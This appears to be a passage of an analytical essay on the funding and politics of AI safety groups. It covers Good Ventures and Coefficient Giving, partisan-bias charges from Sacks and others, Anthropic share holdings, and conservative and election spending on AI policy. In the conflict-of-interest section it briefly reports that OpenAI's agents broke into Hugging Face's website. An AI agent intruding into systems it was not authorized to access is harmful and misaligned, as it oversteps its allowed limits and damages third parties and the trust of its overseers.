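The closest thing to a first-hand account comes from the commenter in the LessWrong thread who claimed a "pretty different lens" from Habryka's. The commenter reported seeing Open Philanthropy try to "block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risks to policymakers, and described cultural pressure on people around Open Philanthropy to "stay in line" and check with others before acting. If this is accurate, grantees did adjust their behavior without formal orders, which Habryka's argument depends on. But the commenter thought Open Philanthropy objected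 to inexperienced messengers, not to Republican audiences, and said the blocking had become less severe.

Horizon's actions in 2025 are better evidence. That summer, it held a workshop in Washington for people considering careers in AI policy, along with a reception co-hosted by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). Good Ventures had given FAI its exit grant about a year earlier and became more open to right-of-center work a few months after the workshop. A grantee worried about associating with groups seen as right-leaning would be unlikely to have chosen FAI as a partner.

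Harvard's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026), a notice for students, advertised another joint workshop in August 2026. According to the notice, the 2025 event had 42 participants, some of whom were by then working at or affiliated with the White House science office, the American Enterprise Institute, the Heritage Foundation or FAI. Many past participants had gone on to other Horizon or FAI programs, including FAI's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship.

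Habryka predicted that Horizon's funding would be in danger if it became publicly associated with the right. Horizon has moved somewhat in that direction, and its 2026 class was its largest, so it evidently found funding. This only partly tests his prediction, because the tax filings stop at 2024 and Good Ventures changed its position in late 2025.

The Center for AI Policy is another, weaker counterexample, since it courted Republicans even though it wanted Open Philanthropy's support. Green-Lowe did not suggest that Open Philanthropy turned it down because of this outreach.

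These examples count against the strong version of Habryka's claim, that one could be "confident" grantees would avoid the right, but they don't rule out a weaker effect. Horizon had other donors, and by 2025 a group that ignored Republicans would have had little influence in Washington. A smaller group that depended almost entirely on Good Ventures might have avoided the right, especially before the election.

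### How many of the staff are Republicans?

The same commenter also wrote that many of the projects Open Philanthropy supported as bipartisan were "quite left-coded", and suggested asking what percentage of any new bipartisan initiative's staff was Republican. The commenter allowed that a staff that was 90 percent Democratic could sometimes work well with both parties, but said that other such staffs had few or no Republican contacts, no real interest in Republican ideas and only a superficial understanding of the party's positions. The commenter did not name any of these projects or say how common they were.

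The question is useful because contacts are hard to fake. Someone who has spent five years working for House Republicans knows which staffers will return a call, and which arguments about AI will sound to them like a case for a new federal bureaucracy. A group can call itself bipartisan without employing anyone like that. But party membership is usually private, and some nominal Republicans may have few useful contacts. A better test might count how many employees have worked for Republican officials or conservative organizations, which their public biographies often show.

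Horizon's placement figures record where fellows work, not what they believe, so they don't answer the commenter's question. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum", but that doesn't show how many are liberal or conservative. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the program valued ideological diversity, and Horizon and Open Philanthropy both denied screening people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Even so, a program that recruits many applicants from among people already interested in global catastrophic risks will probably get more liberals than conservatives.

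Muehlhauser acknowledged that most people in the AI policy field, "whether we fund them or not", leaned left. He gave no figures, but he was responsible for the largest funder's grants in this area, so he probably knew as many of these people as anyone.

A left-leaning workforce would limit Republican outreach even if every funder were indifferent to party. If 10 percent of the people qualified for AI policy jobs were conservatives, and ten-person groups were staffed at random from this pool, about 35 percent of the groups would have no conservatives and only 7 percent would have three or more. Real hiring is likely to be more lopsided, because people recommend their friends. The groups with no conservatives would have to approach Republican offices without an introduction, and they would get fewer meetings and less candid advice about why a policy proposal was unpopular. They would also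 write fewer good grant proposals for work with conservatives, so a neutral funder would make fewer grants for it.

This makes the deterrent difficult to detect. A group with hardly any Republican contacts might be afraid of its donor, or it might not know any Republicans, and the commenter's test would give the same result in both cases. Comparing groups with similar staffs but different donors could distinguish the two explanations, as could checking whether groups that relied on Good Ventures cut back their Republican contacts after its attitude changed, but nobody seems to have done either.

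The workforce is probably the larger obstacle, since it affects groups that never had money from Good Ventures and the evidence for it is much better. But the funder's choices also affect the workforce. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had focused much of its AI funding on developing talent, so the people it helped into the field will influence the field's politics for years. Horizon can help a little when a fellow leaves a Republican office with new contacts, and FAI's fellowship helps more directly by teaching AI policy to conservatives. Training enough people with Republican networks takes much longer than reassuring a nervous grantee, which Good Ventures could have done with one clear sentence about conservative partners.

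## The charge that safety groups answer to one Democratic donor

Reassuring grantees would not have answered a broader complaint from outside the field. In its strongest form, the complaint is that one couple funds most AI safety groups and gives political money only to Democrats, and that the groups' policy positions follow from this, even though they call themselves nonpartisan. The claims about money are mostly true. The claim about policy has the least evidence behind it, but it matters most to a Republican deciding whether to listen to these groups.

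### One couple's share of the money

The four largest funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s estimates spent a total of $525 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving accounted for 76 percent of that. The couple's own share of all funding must be lower, because some of Coefficient Giving's money came from donors other than Good Ventures and the total leaves out smaller funders. Todd's figure of more than half, for 2024, is probably safer.

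The average does not hold for every group. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), for example, received more from Tallinn than from Good Ventures between 2023 and 2025. But the money also reaches people who report on the field. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main donor.

A group answers to a donor only if it also has something to fear from him. The June 2024 exits are better evidence of a reason for fear than anything the critics cite. Moskovitz dropped groups whose work he considered probably valuable, so other grantees could reasonably conclude that good work would not be enough to keep their grants.

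### Moskovitz's donations to Democrats

In September 2016, Moskovitz promised $20 million to help defeat Donald Trump, whose appeal to struggling Americans he called "quite possibly a deliberate con" (Bykowicz 2016, *Facebook co-founder promises to pledge $20 million to defeat Trump*). Within weeks he and his wife gave another $15 million, for a total of $35 million, JTA reported, citing Politico. The couple had written that they felt compelled to act despite their reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections.

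Moskovitz spent more than $50 million to elect Joe Biden in 2020. The true figure may be as high as $100 million, according to *DustinBucks* (Schleifer, 2024), because some political nonprofits do not have to name their donors. In the 2024 cycle he gave $38 million to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, according to The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates.

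His donations over the three presidential cycles total about $123 million, using the lower figure for 2020. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, puts his political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats. Gifts in midterm years could easily account for the difference, and nobody seems to dispute that the money went to Democrats.

Partisan donations do not imply partisan grants. For years the couple were large Democratic donors whose philanthropy also funded some conservative work. The first grant to the American Conservative Union Foundation came only four months before Moskovitz pledged $20 million against the Republican nominee. The 2024 exclusion of right-of-center grantees made it harder to argue that the couple's grants were nonpartisan.

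### Whether policy positions follow the money

Open Philanthropy has credited its grantees with influence. In a 2024 post quoted by the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Berger wrote that without them, "policymakers would have been slower to act" when chatbots such as ChatGPT appeared. This supports the view that the money affected policy, but the charge also requires that it pushed policy toward the Democrats.

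The field's employees tend to share the donor's politics. Transformer reported that staff at Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours donated to two congressional candidates popular with Anthropic's employees, including the New York Democrat Alex Bores. But people in AI policy mostly lean left regardless of who funds them, so one would expect donations like these even if Moskovitz influenced no one.

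The policies fit the charge poorly. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, called chip export controls arguably one of the field's main examples of concrete progress, and Senator Jim Banks's chip bill shows that some Republicans also want to restrict foreign sales. The Bull Moose Project itself complains that the network is copying SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. Republicans dominate all five legislatures, so those bills could hardly pass without Republican support.

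Defenders also point out that grantees disagree with one another and with their funder. FAI's Samuel Hammond has warned about governments adopting AI too slowly, an unusual worry in the field. Habryka criticized Moskovitz publicly and at great length, but he had already lost his funding, so his criticism is weak evidence of what current grantees feel free to say. Grantees can also disagree about remedies while nearly all believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and some critics object to that belief more than to any particular bill.

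A funder can shape a field without telling anyone what to think. Suppose ten groups apply for money and a funder picks the four that already agree with it. If those four grow and most of the others fold, the range of views in the field narrows to suit the donor, even though no surviving group has taken orders. To distinguish this kind of selection from obedience, someone would have to compare what groups advocated before and after their first grant, and the critics have not done so.

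This is the most plausible version of the charge, and Good Ventures' refusal to fund some right-of-center advocacy is an example of it. There is much less evidence that safety groups obey the donor.

### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He alleged that Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and other wealthy effective altruists had paid for a $1 billion campaign (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strictly regulating or halting advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their funding to a few donors, including Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest.

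The total is plausible, but Sacks's phrase "propaganda money" describes it poorly. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put Open Philanthropy's share at more than $580 million and described its purpose as building a field of researchers. Muehlhauser considered public argument a small part of the work needed and thought most progress came from people working behind the scenes. That might worry a critic for other reasons, but one would not expect someone running a publicity campaign to spend the money this way.

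Sacks cited polling as evidence that the campaign had worked. The polling found that 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for this to show what a few donors achieved. A comparison with democracies where these donors spent little would have been more informative.

An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI had enormous potential, that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its concern about the risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a stronger argument. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction risks that preoccupied the billionaires. If a campaign about extinction had created the public's distrust, people should have absorbed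 more of its message.

Adelstein also called the field "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics claimed. Weiss-Blatt regarded it as a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. The two descriptions can be compatible, since hundreds of groups can depend on the same few donors without coordinating with one another.

### The "$43 Billion Machine"

The Bull Moose Project made the partisan charge more directly in 2026. It described a network of donors and people connected to Anthropic, the AI developer, that channels money to "left-of-center causes" through front groups, captive think tanks and other intermediaries.

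The report's $43 billion total combines $5.9 billion already spent with $37.8 billion in public commitments, so about 86 percent of the "machine" is expected future spending. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the report assumes that this money will go to politically aligned nonprofits. It names the Center for AI Safety as part of the funders' infrastructure, but if Todd was right, the largest of those funders was giving the center no money in 2024.

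The report also credits Coefficient Giving with $3.9 billion in grants, as though all of it were part of the same political effort. But Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that the couple's biggest gifts went to global health. The Malaria Consortium received at least $300 million, Evidence Action $200 million and Helen Keller International $100 million. Together, those three charities received more than AI safety, which got $580 million according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, or about 12 percent of the $5 billion Good Ventures has given away in total.

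This is a good reply to the claim that the whole philanthropy is a political machine, but not to the claim that AI safety groups depend on it. A donor could spend 12 percent of his money on a field and still supply most of that field's budget. The 12 percent figure is also out of date if the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s figure of $400 million in AI safety spending in 2025 is roughly right. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that Coefficient was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, and Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reports that it was considering a $1 billion push on AI. Depending on how many years the $1 billion covers, AI may soon be one of Coefficient's largest causes.

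Mizell's September 15 article for Fox News called Moskovitz a Democratic megadonor and reported accusations that his network was fueling a coordinated campaign of "AI doomerism". Two days later, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied the groups to Anthropic rather than to a political party.

### The Anthropic shares

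Sacks had accused Anthropic of something similar in October 2025, when he said its co-founder Jack Clark was concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting rules written to suit the company they are supposed to restrain. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line for the company's opponents and thought Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere.

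On September 14, 2026, the commentator Kevin Bass extended the accusation to Good Ventures in a post on X (kevinnbass, 2026). Bass alleged that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation, that their value had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that they now made up most of its portfolio. He argued that safety groups dependent on the foundation's grants therefore needed Anthropic to succeed. His main example was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which he described as "on Anthropic's payroll".

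Part of the charge is well supported. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and used to attend its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times report of November 19, 2026, quoted at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The newspaper estimated that the stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

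The Times report therefore confirms the transfer and its rough scale, but not the $7.7 billion or the identity of the nonprofit. Good Ventures is an obvious guess, but ProPublica's latest tax data for the foundation cover the year ending in June 2024, several months before the transfer. Private foundations have to list their investments in their annual returns, so the following year's return should show whether Good Ventures received the shares.

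Even if Bass's figures are right, he goes much too far in predicting that the collapse of Anthropic would cripple or kill the organizations that warn about AI. The foundation, their main donor, reported $7.94 billion in assets before the transfer. The $7.7 billion in Anthropic shares would make up about 49 percent of the combined total. If the shares became worthless, the foundation would still have billions of dollars and be roughly the size it was in 2024, when it was already the largest funder in the field.

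METR's incentive to protect Anthropic is also indirect. A harsh evaluation would reduce METR's funding this way only if it lowered Anthropic's share price, the lower price shrank the foundation's budget, and the foundation passed the cut on to METR or to another funder that supports it. METR has not acted as if it were worried about this. It has questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's risk reports, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

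Moskovitz has criticized Anthropic too. He told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that the company and its competitors should slow down. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares, though he loses nothing by calling for one.

A more serious conflict of interest arises when a grantee investigates one of Anthropic's competitors. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, was one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares, then a large Anthropic shareholder was helping to pay for the investigation of Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI itself chose Redwood, and nothing suggests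 that the money affected the findings, but the arrangement would raise questions in any other industry. Good Ventures could answer some of them by disclosing what it owns.

Stan also argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the value of AI companies, because shareholders in those companies will provide much of the philanthropic money that Berger expects. This concern would apply equally, without any conspiracy, to a group funded by a Republican with a large stake in OpenAI.

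### The critics' own donors

Defenders of the safety groups also reply that their opponents have wealthy backers with more obvious motives. Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates for Congress, received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, then dropped plans to give the same amount again. Together these donations were about twice Moskovitz's reported gift to Future Forward in 2024, and an AI investor has far more to gain from weak AI rules than Moskovitz had from a Harris presidency.

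Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Anthropic is one of the donors, so not all of this money goes toward opposing regulation. Sacks also runs a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures.

This shows that both sides have interests, but it doesn't refute the charge, since someone with a financial motive can still be right about who pays for a think tank. Adelstein likewise said that wealthy people's support for an idea was no argument against it.

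### Did the withdrawal feed the charge?

Critics had made most of the charge by October 2023, eight months before Good Ventures announced its exits in June 2024. That month, Politico described a network of AI advisers, financed mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, that was helping to shape Congress's plans to regulate AI and might benefit leading AI companies. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) developed the same argument. It cited $15.5 million in Open Philanthropy grants to the think tank RAND, whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology and national security policy in the Biden administration and had just become a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

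The main change afterwards was in who made the charge. Critics in 2023 feared that the network served Silicon Valley. By 2025, the critics were officials in a Republican administration that wanted AI to advance quickly. According to Fortune (2025), Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally allied itself with the left and was angry about losing influence. In March 2026, a post by Sacks highlighting that Biden's AI staff had gone to work at Anthropic drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). These complaints concern Biden's officials and their next jobs, which Good Ventures' grants to conservative groups would not have changed.

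The charge also draws on hostility to effective altruism, which has little to do with the withdrawal. Sacks named Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster, alongside Moskovitz. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) objects to the philosophy itself, particularly the idea that a distant stranger has the same moral claim on you as your own daughter. Readers who find that idea repellent would not change their minds if they learned that effective altruists had paid for a conservative fellowship.

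The critics also don't seem to have used the withdrawal as evidence. Sacks's argument as Roytburg reported it, the Bull Moose Project's summary and Bass's long post all omit it. A Democratic donor's refusal to fund some conservative groups would be nearly ideal evidence for them, and Muehlhauser had confirmed it on a public forum in 2024. The most likely explanation is that they had never heard of it.

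The timing doesn't suggest a strong connection either. Open Philanthropy announced in October 2025 that Good Ventures had become more open to right-of-center work. Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" the following month, and the articles by Mizell and Crozier came out almost a year later. The midterm elections and Anthropic's preparations to go public explain the September 2026 attacks much better than a funding decision made two years earlier.

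The withdrawal could still have done damage indirectly, by leaving safety groups with fewer conservative grantees to point to. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, offers some support for this. In an article about left-leaning money behind groups working on AI and elections, it mentioned FAI's $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, almost half of which was the exit grant, under the heading "Balance on the Right". A skeptical outlet therefore used the grants as evidence that FAI had donors on both sides.

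Other critics might have seen additional conservative grantees as further evidence of infiltration. The Bull Moose Project complains that fellowships paid for by Coefficient Giving have "embedded" sympathetic people across Senate offices and federal agencies. Horizon had placed more fellows in Republican congressional offices than in Democratic ones, but that evidently does not satisfy critics who object to the funder. A Republican staffer with no firm opinion of Moskovitz might be easier to persuade.

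The amounts were also small. Renewing FAI's 2023 grant every year would have given a spokesperson one good example to cite, but it would hardly have created a reputation for balance.

A larger effect would have to come from groups that never started because their founders expected no support, as Habryka feared. Those founders could have made the case for AI safety to other conservatives, which would have helped far more than a line in a funder's press statement. By July 2026, the advocacy group Public First Action had launched a $15 million project to build Republican support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). It is unclear how much Good Ventures added to the need for this project, because the administration's hostility and the field's left-leaning workforce would have made it attractive anyway.

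## The 2025 reopening and the new donors of 2026

Good Ventures had relaxed its restriction about nine months before Public First Action announced that project. In an October 1, 2025 comment on the June 2024 announcement, Berger wrote that Good Ventures was "open to considering a wider range" of right-of-center AI policy recommendations, which it would judge case by case for the time being.

### A wider range, case by case

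As chief executive, Berger confirmed what Muehlhauser had told a reader eleven months earlier, that Good Ventures had treated right-of-center AI policy as a separate category and had not wanted to fund some of it. Berger also attributed the restriction to the donor, since the change was in Good Ventures' willingness to consider such work.

Berger did not describe the old range or the new one. A conservative think tank could not tell from the comment whether Good Ventures would now give it general support or only fund a narrow research project that had little to do with the rest of its work. In the same comment, Good Ventures was open to "supporting" work on digital minds, and Open Philanthropy was already deciding whether to invite applications. For right-of-center policy, Good Ventures was only open to "considering" more work. The difference may be loose wording in a short comment, but it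 reads as though the foundation had gone further on digital minds.

Berger gave no reason for the change. A general loosening of Good Ventures' funding restrictions would fit the evidence better than a political explanation, because on the same day it also reopened digital minds and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy, the study of humanity's long-run prospects. Perhaps the founders had more time, or more confidence in their adviser. Republican control of Washington is another possible reason, since anyone who wanted a federal AI law now needed Republican votes, but it would not explain why the other areas reopened.

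For conservative policy work, Good Ventures was going back from Moskovitz's "broad strokes" to judging grants case by case, which takes the attention it had said it lacked. It might approve a conservative group's proposal, but program officers had no published rule for estimating how likely that was. Berger hoped to develop clearer parameters and share them later.

Open Philanthropy did not consider any of this "a huge update" in practice, because it was working more and more with other donors. It wanted to hear about the best opportunities whether or not they suited Good Ventures. Muehlhauser had said the same in 2024. This is probably right about a group that the staff already knew and other donors liked, but it is less convincing for someone deciding whether to start a group.

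Few such people would have heard the news anyway. It appeared among more than a hundred comments on a post over a year old, on a website for effective altruists. Twelve days later another user reposted it because some readers seemed to have missed it.

### Grants since the reopening

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November, does not appear to have published any grant to a right-of-center AI policy group since the update. The latest on record is the $423,500 exit grant that Good Ventures made to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) in July 2024. FAI names Coefficient Giving among the major supporters it has had, but the list is undated, and the grants of 2023 and 2024 are enough to explain the entry.

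This is weaker evidence than it would be for a funder that published everything. Coefficient describes the grants on its AI page as "featured", its database has generally left out other donors' money, and a proposal that arrived in late 2025 might have taken most of a year to appear publicly. Good Ventures may have funded a conservative group that nobody has announced, but the record does rule out a visible burst of such grants.

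The best sign of a real change is the $785,000 that FAI received from Moskovitz in 2026 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That was more than either of FAI's earlier grants from Good Ventures and about 80 percent of the two combined. The grant is hard to reconcile with any lasting objection to FAI. But because it came through the fund's recommenders rather than Coefficient, it doesn't show that Moskovitz sought out a conservative group, only that he was willing to have his money go to one.

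Moskovitz also helped pay for Lightcone Commons, a grant process that Habryka announced in 2026. It uses the same method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with four rounds a year and less work for applicants. Two years after Good Ventures cut off Habryka's organization, Moskovitz has evidently become more comfortable letting others choose grants, at least for limited sums.

Coefficient also changed its staff, hiring Caleb Watney in July 2026 to run its grants for US AI policy, which Muehlhauser had overseen until then. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a nonpartisan think tank that Coefficient had supported early on. Before that, he worked at the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, which both favor free markets, and at the center-left Progressive Policy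 Institute. Muehlhauser helped recruit him.

Habryka had complained in 2024 that Muehlhauser's team did not know the people who could do good work on the right. Given his career, Watney probably knows more of them, and he was hiring a team in Washington to look for grantees. If good conservative proposals were scarce partly because the team knew too few people on the right, the shortage should start to ease under Watney, though a few months is too short a time to tell.

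### Public First Action's $15 million

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, founded Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). The group is tied to three political committees: Defending Our Values for Republicans, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

By the end of June 2026 the group had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given $20 million at the start and nothing more by then. After the November elections, *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put Anthropic's total at $40 million. A 501(c)(4) generally does not have to name its donors, so the public does not know who gave most of the rest. That secrecy is awkward for a group trying to win over conservatives, because it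 cannot easily prove to suspicious Republicans that its money does not come from the usual Democratic donors.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (July 17, 2026) gives the fullest account of the conservative project. The project began with more than $7 million of advertising supporting conservative lawmakers who favored regulating AI, including Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. Some of the money would pay for polls of conservatives' attitudes to AI. Over the following month the group planned ads for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and other sensitive technology. It would also support members who had helped keep "preemption", a federal override of state AI laws, out of the annual defense bill.

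Most of this rewards Republicans who already agree. Chip controls appeal to people worried about China, and leaving AI laws to the states appeals to people who distrust Washington, so a conservative can support both without thinking about an AI catastrophe. Hawley had won re-election in 2024 and was not on the ballot, so the ads make more sense as protection against Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC, which had been spending against candidates who wanted regulation. Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", and seeing that promise kept could make other Republicans a little more willing to back safeguards too.

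There is little evidence of how conservatives received the project. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reported it straightforwardly, describing Public First Action as an AI safety group and naming the four lawmakers. Republicans were split over AI regulation. Building America's Future, a pro-Trump nonprofit, bought a six-figure round of ads urging Congress to pass the single federal standard the president wanted, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. By September, Trump's allies were attacking Anthropic and the safety groups around it, which is unlikely to have helped Public First Action, whose best-known donor was Anthropic.

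Gage found that the Democrats whom Public First's network backed won in the November elections, while most of its Republicans lost, including House candidates in Texas, Alabama and Florida. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was one Republican it backed who won. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so the defeats are weak evidence about whether conservative voters liked the message on AI. They do leave the group with fewer Republican allies in the next Congress than it spent money to elect.

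### Conservatives who raised their own money

Like Public First Action, the Alliance for a Better Future wanted a conservative case for AI rules. Several conservative organizations launched it in March 2026, as reported in Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and American Principles Project. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and advertising but did not say who was paying. It accused AI companies of trying to buy legal immunity.

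Gage instead classifies the alliance as a pro-AI group allied with Leading the Future, and reports that it spent about $2 million on three losing Republican Senate candidates. The spending figures could be right even if the label is wrong. The alliance's launch materials and membership fit the first description much better, since groups that campaign against pornography and for children's online safety are unlikely to side with the technology industry.

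Brad Littlejohn, a conservative writer involved in the alliance, announced it in *Fighting for a Better Future*, where he called conservative AI policy "a virtually non-existent domain until quite recently". The America First Policy Institute (2025) announced a $10 million, three-year program on AI that November. That is about $3.3 million a year, roughly six times what Good Ventures gave FAI in 2023. The institute called the program the conservative movement's most significant investment in the subject, which, if true, suggests that the field had been very small.

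These remarks support Muehlhauser's report that he had found few right-of-center projects to recommend, but they don't show why there were so few. They also show that conservatives could raise money for AI policy once their own movement cared about it, though mostly for purposes other than those of AI safety donors. The institute wanted American leadership and help for American workers, in line with the Trump administration's plans, and the alliance talked mainly about families. It is unclear whether either would have supported a think tank that wanted to study how an AI system might escape human control.

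### Election money

Much larger sums went into campaigns. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on races in both parties during the 2026 cycle. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. Eliosoff had watched the crypto industry frighten candidates in 2024 and did not want AI companies to do the same.

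The donors Curi interviewed said party was not their main motive, but nine of the ten candidates targeted in the general election by Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, were Republicans. All ten candidates lost. Guardrails Alliance, which was founded by Democratic organizers and is supported by tech workers, raised $11.7 million. Its director, Shaunna Thomas, told Curi that opposing the Trump administration on AI was "a very important place for Democrats to be stepping into".

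One of the ten was Representative Tom Barrett of Michigan. In July, he had joined two Democrats in introducing a bill to require human oversight when the military uses lethal AI weapons. The groups may have had good reasons to oppose Barrett, and the Democratic wave might have been enough to beat him anyway. But a Republican thinking about sponsoring an AI safety bill could reasonably conclude that it would earn him no protection from this side.

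Gage separates these "AI populists" from the AI safety movement because they care more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. The distinction is fair, but trackers of campaign spending count both as "pro-safety", and a defeated congressman's friends probably won't distinguish between them either. This money could do more to make AI safety look like a Democratic cause than Good Ventures' refusal to fund a few think tanks did.

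Some of the new donors moved toward the Republicans. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three federal donations that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made before 2026: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democrat in Virginia and $2,900 to Carrick Flynn, a Democrat in Oregon with effective altruist backing. In April 2026 Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans, with more than half a dozen donations at the legal maximum. Shultz describes Brown as a new donor to Republican causes too. The couple had bought a house in Washington and, according to The Wall Street Journal, privately called themselves allies of the party.

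Shultz considers this a convenient rebranding. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the company sued in March, so it badly needed Republican allies by April. Brown may simply have changed his mind. His motive matters less for conservative AI safety work than where the money goes. A candidate may accept $3,500 from one person for a primary and another $3,500 for a general election. Six gifts at the primary limit therefore come to $21,000, which the candidates can spend on anything.

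### What an ad budget cannot do for a think tank

The $7 million that Public First Action put into its first ads was more than twelve times FAI's 2023 grant from Good Ventures, but none of it was available to FAI for the same purpose. As Transformer explains, a super PAC can spend its money on advertising and advocacy that it does not coordinate with the campaigns it is helping, and a good deal goes to staff salaries. A 501(c)(4) could legally give money to a charity for research, but donors who gave to win an election would question that use.

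A donation to FAI Action, the think tank's 501(c)(4) arm, could help pass a bill that FAI's researchers had suggested, but the researchers would still need funding. Donors also have a tax reason to distinguish between the two organizations. Someone with an income of $5 million who gave $1 million to a 501(c)(3) in 2026 would save about $341,000 in federal tax, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) would save nothing.

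Election money also follows a different schedule, arriving quickly and mostly spent by November. A think tank needs someone who can spend two years learning how chip controls work and still be there when a new senator's aide calls in January. It has to promise that person a salary well before anyone knows who the senator will be. Advertising could not restore the relationships in Congress that the Center for AI Policy lost when it laid off most of its staff.

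The two kinds of work help each other. A think tank could use the polls that Public First Action is paying for to learn which arguments persuade conservatives. A Republican who feels safe from industry attack ads is more likely to want a conservative expert's draft bill, but someone has to have written that draft first.

OpenAI's grants to think tanks come closer to filling that need. In August 2026 the company announced $1 million for 14 projects, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). The conservative American Enterprise Institute received money to study how AI is disrupting American work, jointly with the liberal Urban Institute. The Tax Foundation and the Progressive Policy Institute also received grants.

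The average is about $71,000 a project, enough to pay one researcher for part of a year. The projects concern economic opportunity and society's ability to adapt, so a think tank could not use the money to study whether OpenAI's next model was safe to release. The money is a useful supplement for an institution the size of the American Enterprise Institute, but it is too little to sustain a new conservative group.

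### Coefficient Giving's share

Coefficient is giving more than ever but will probably account for a smaller share of the total. The AI Safety Funder Bulletin gives these rough figures for 2025 and expectations for 2026, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
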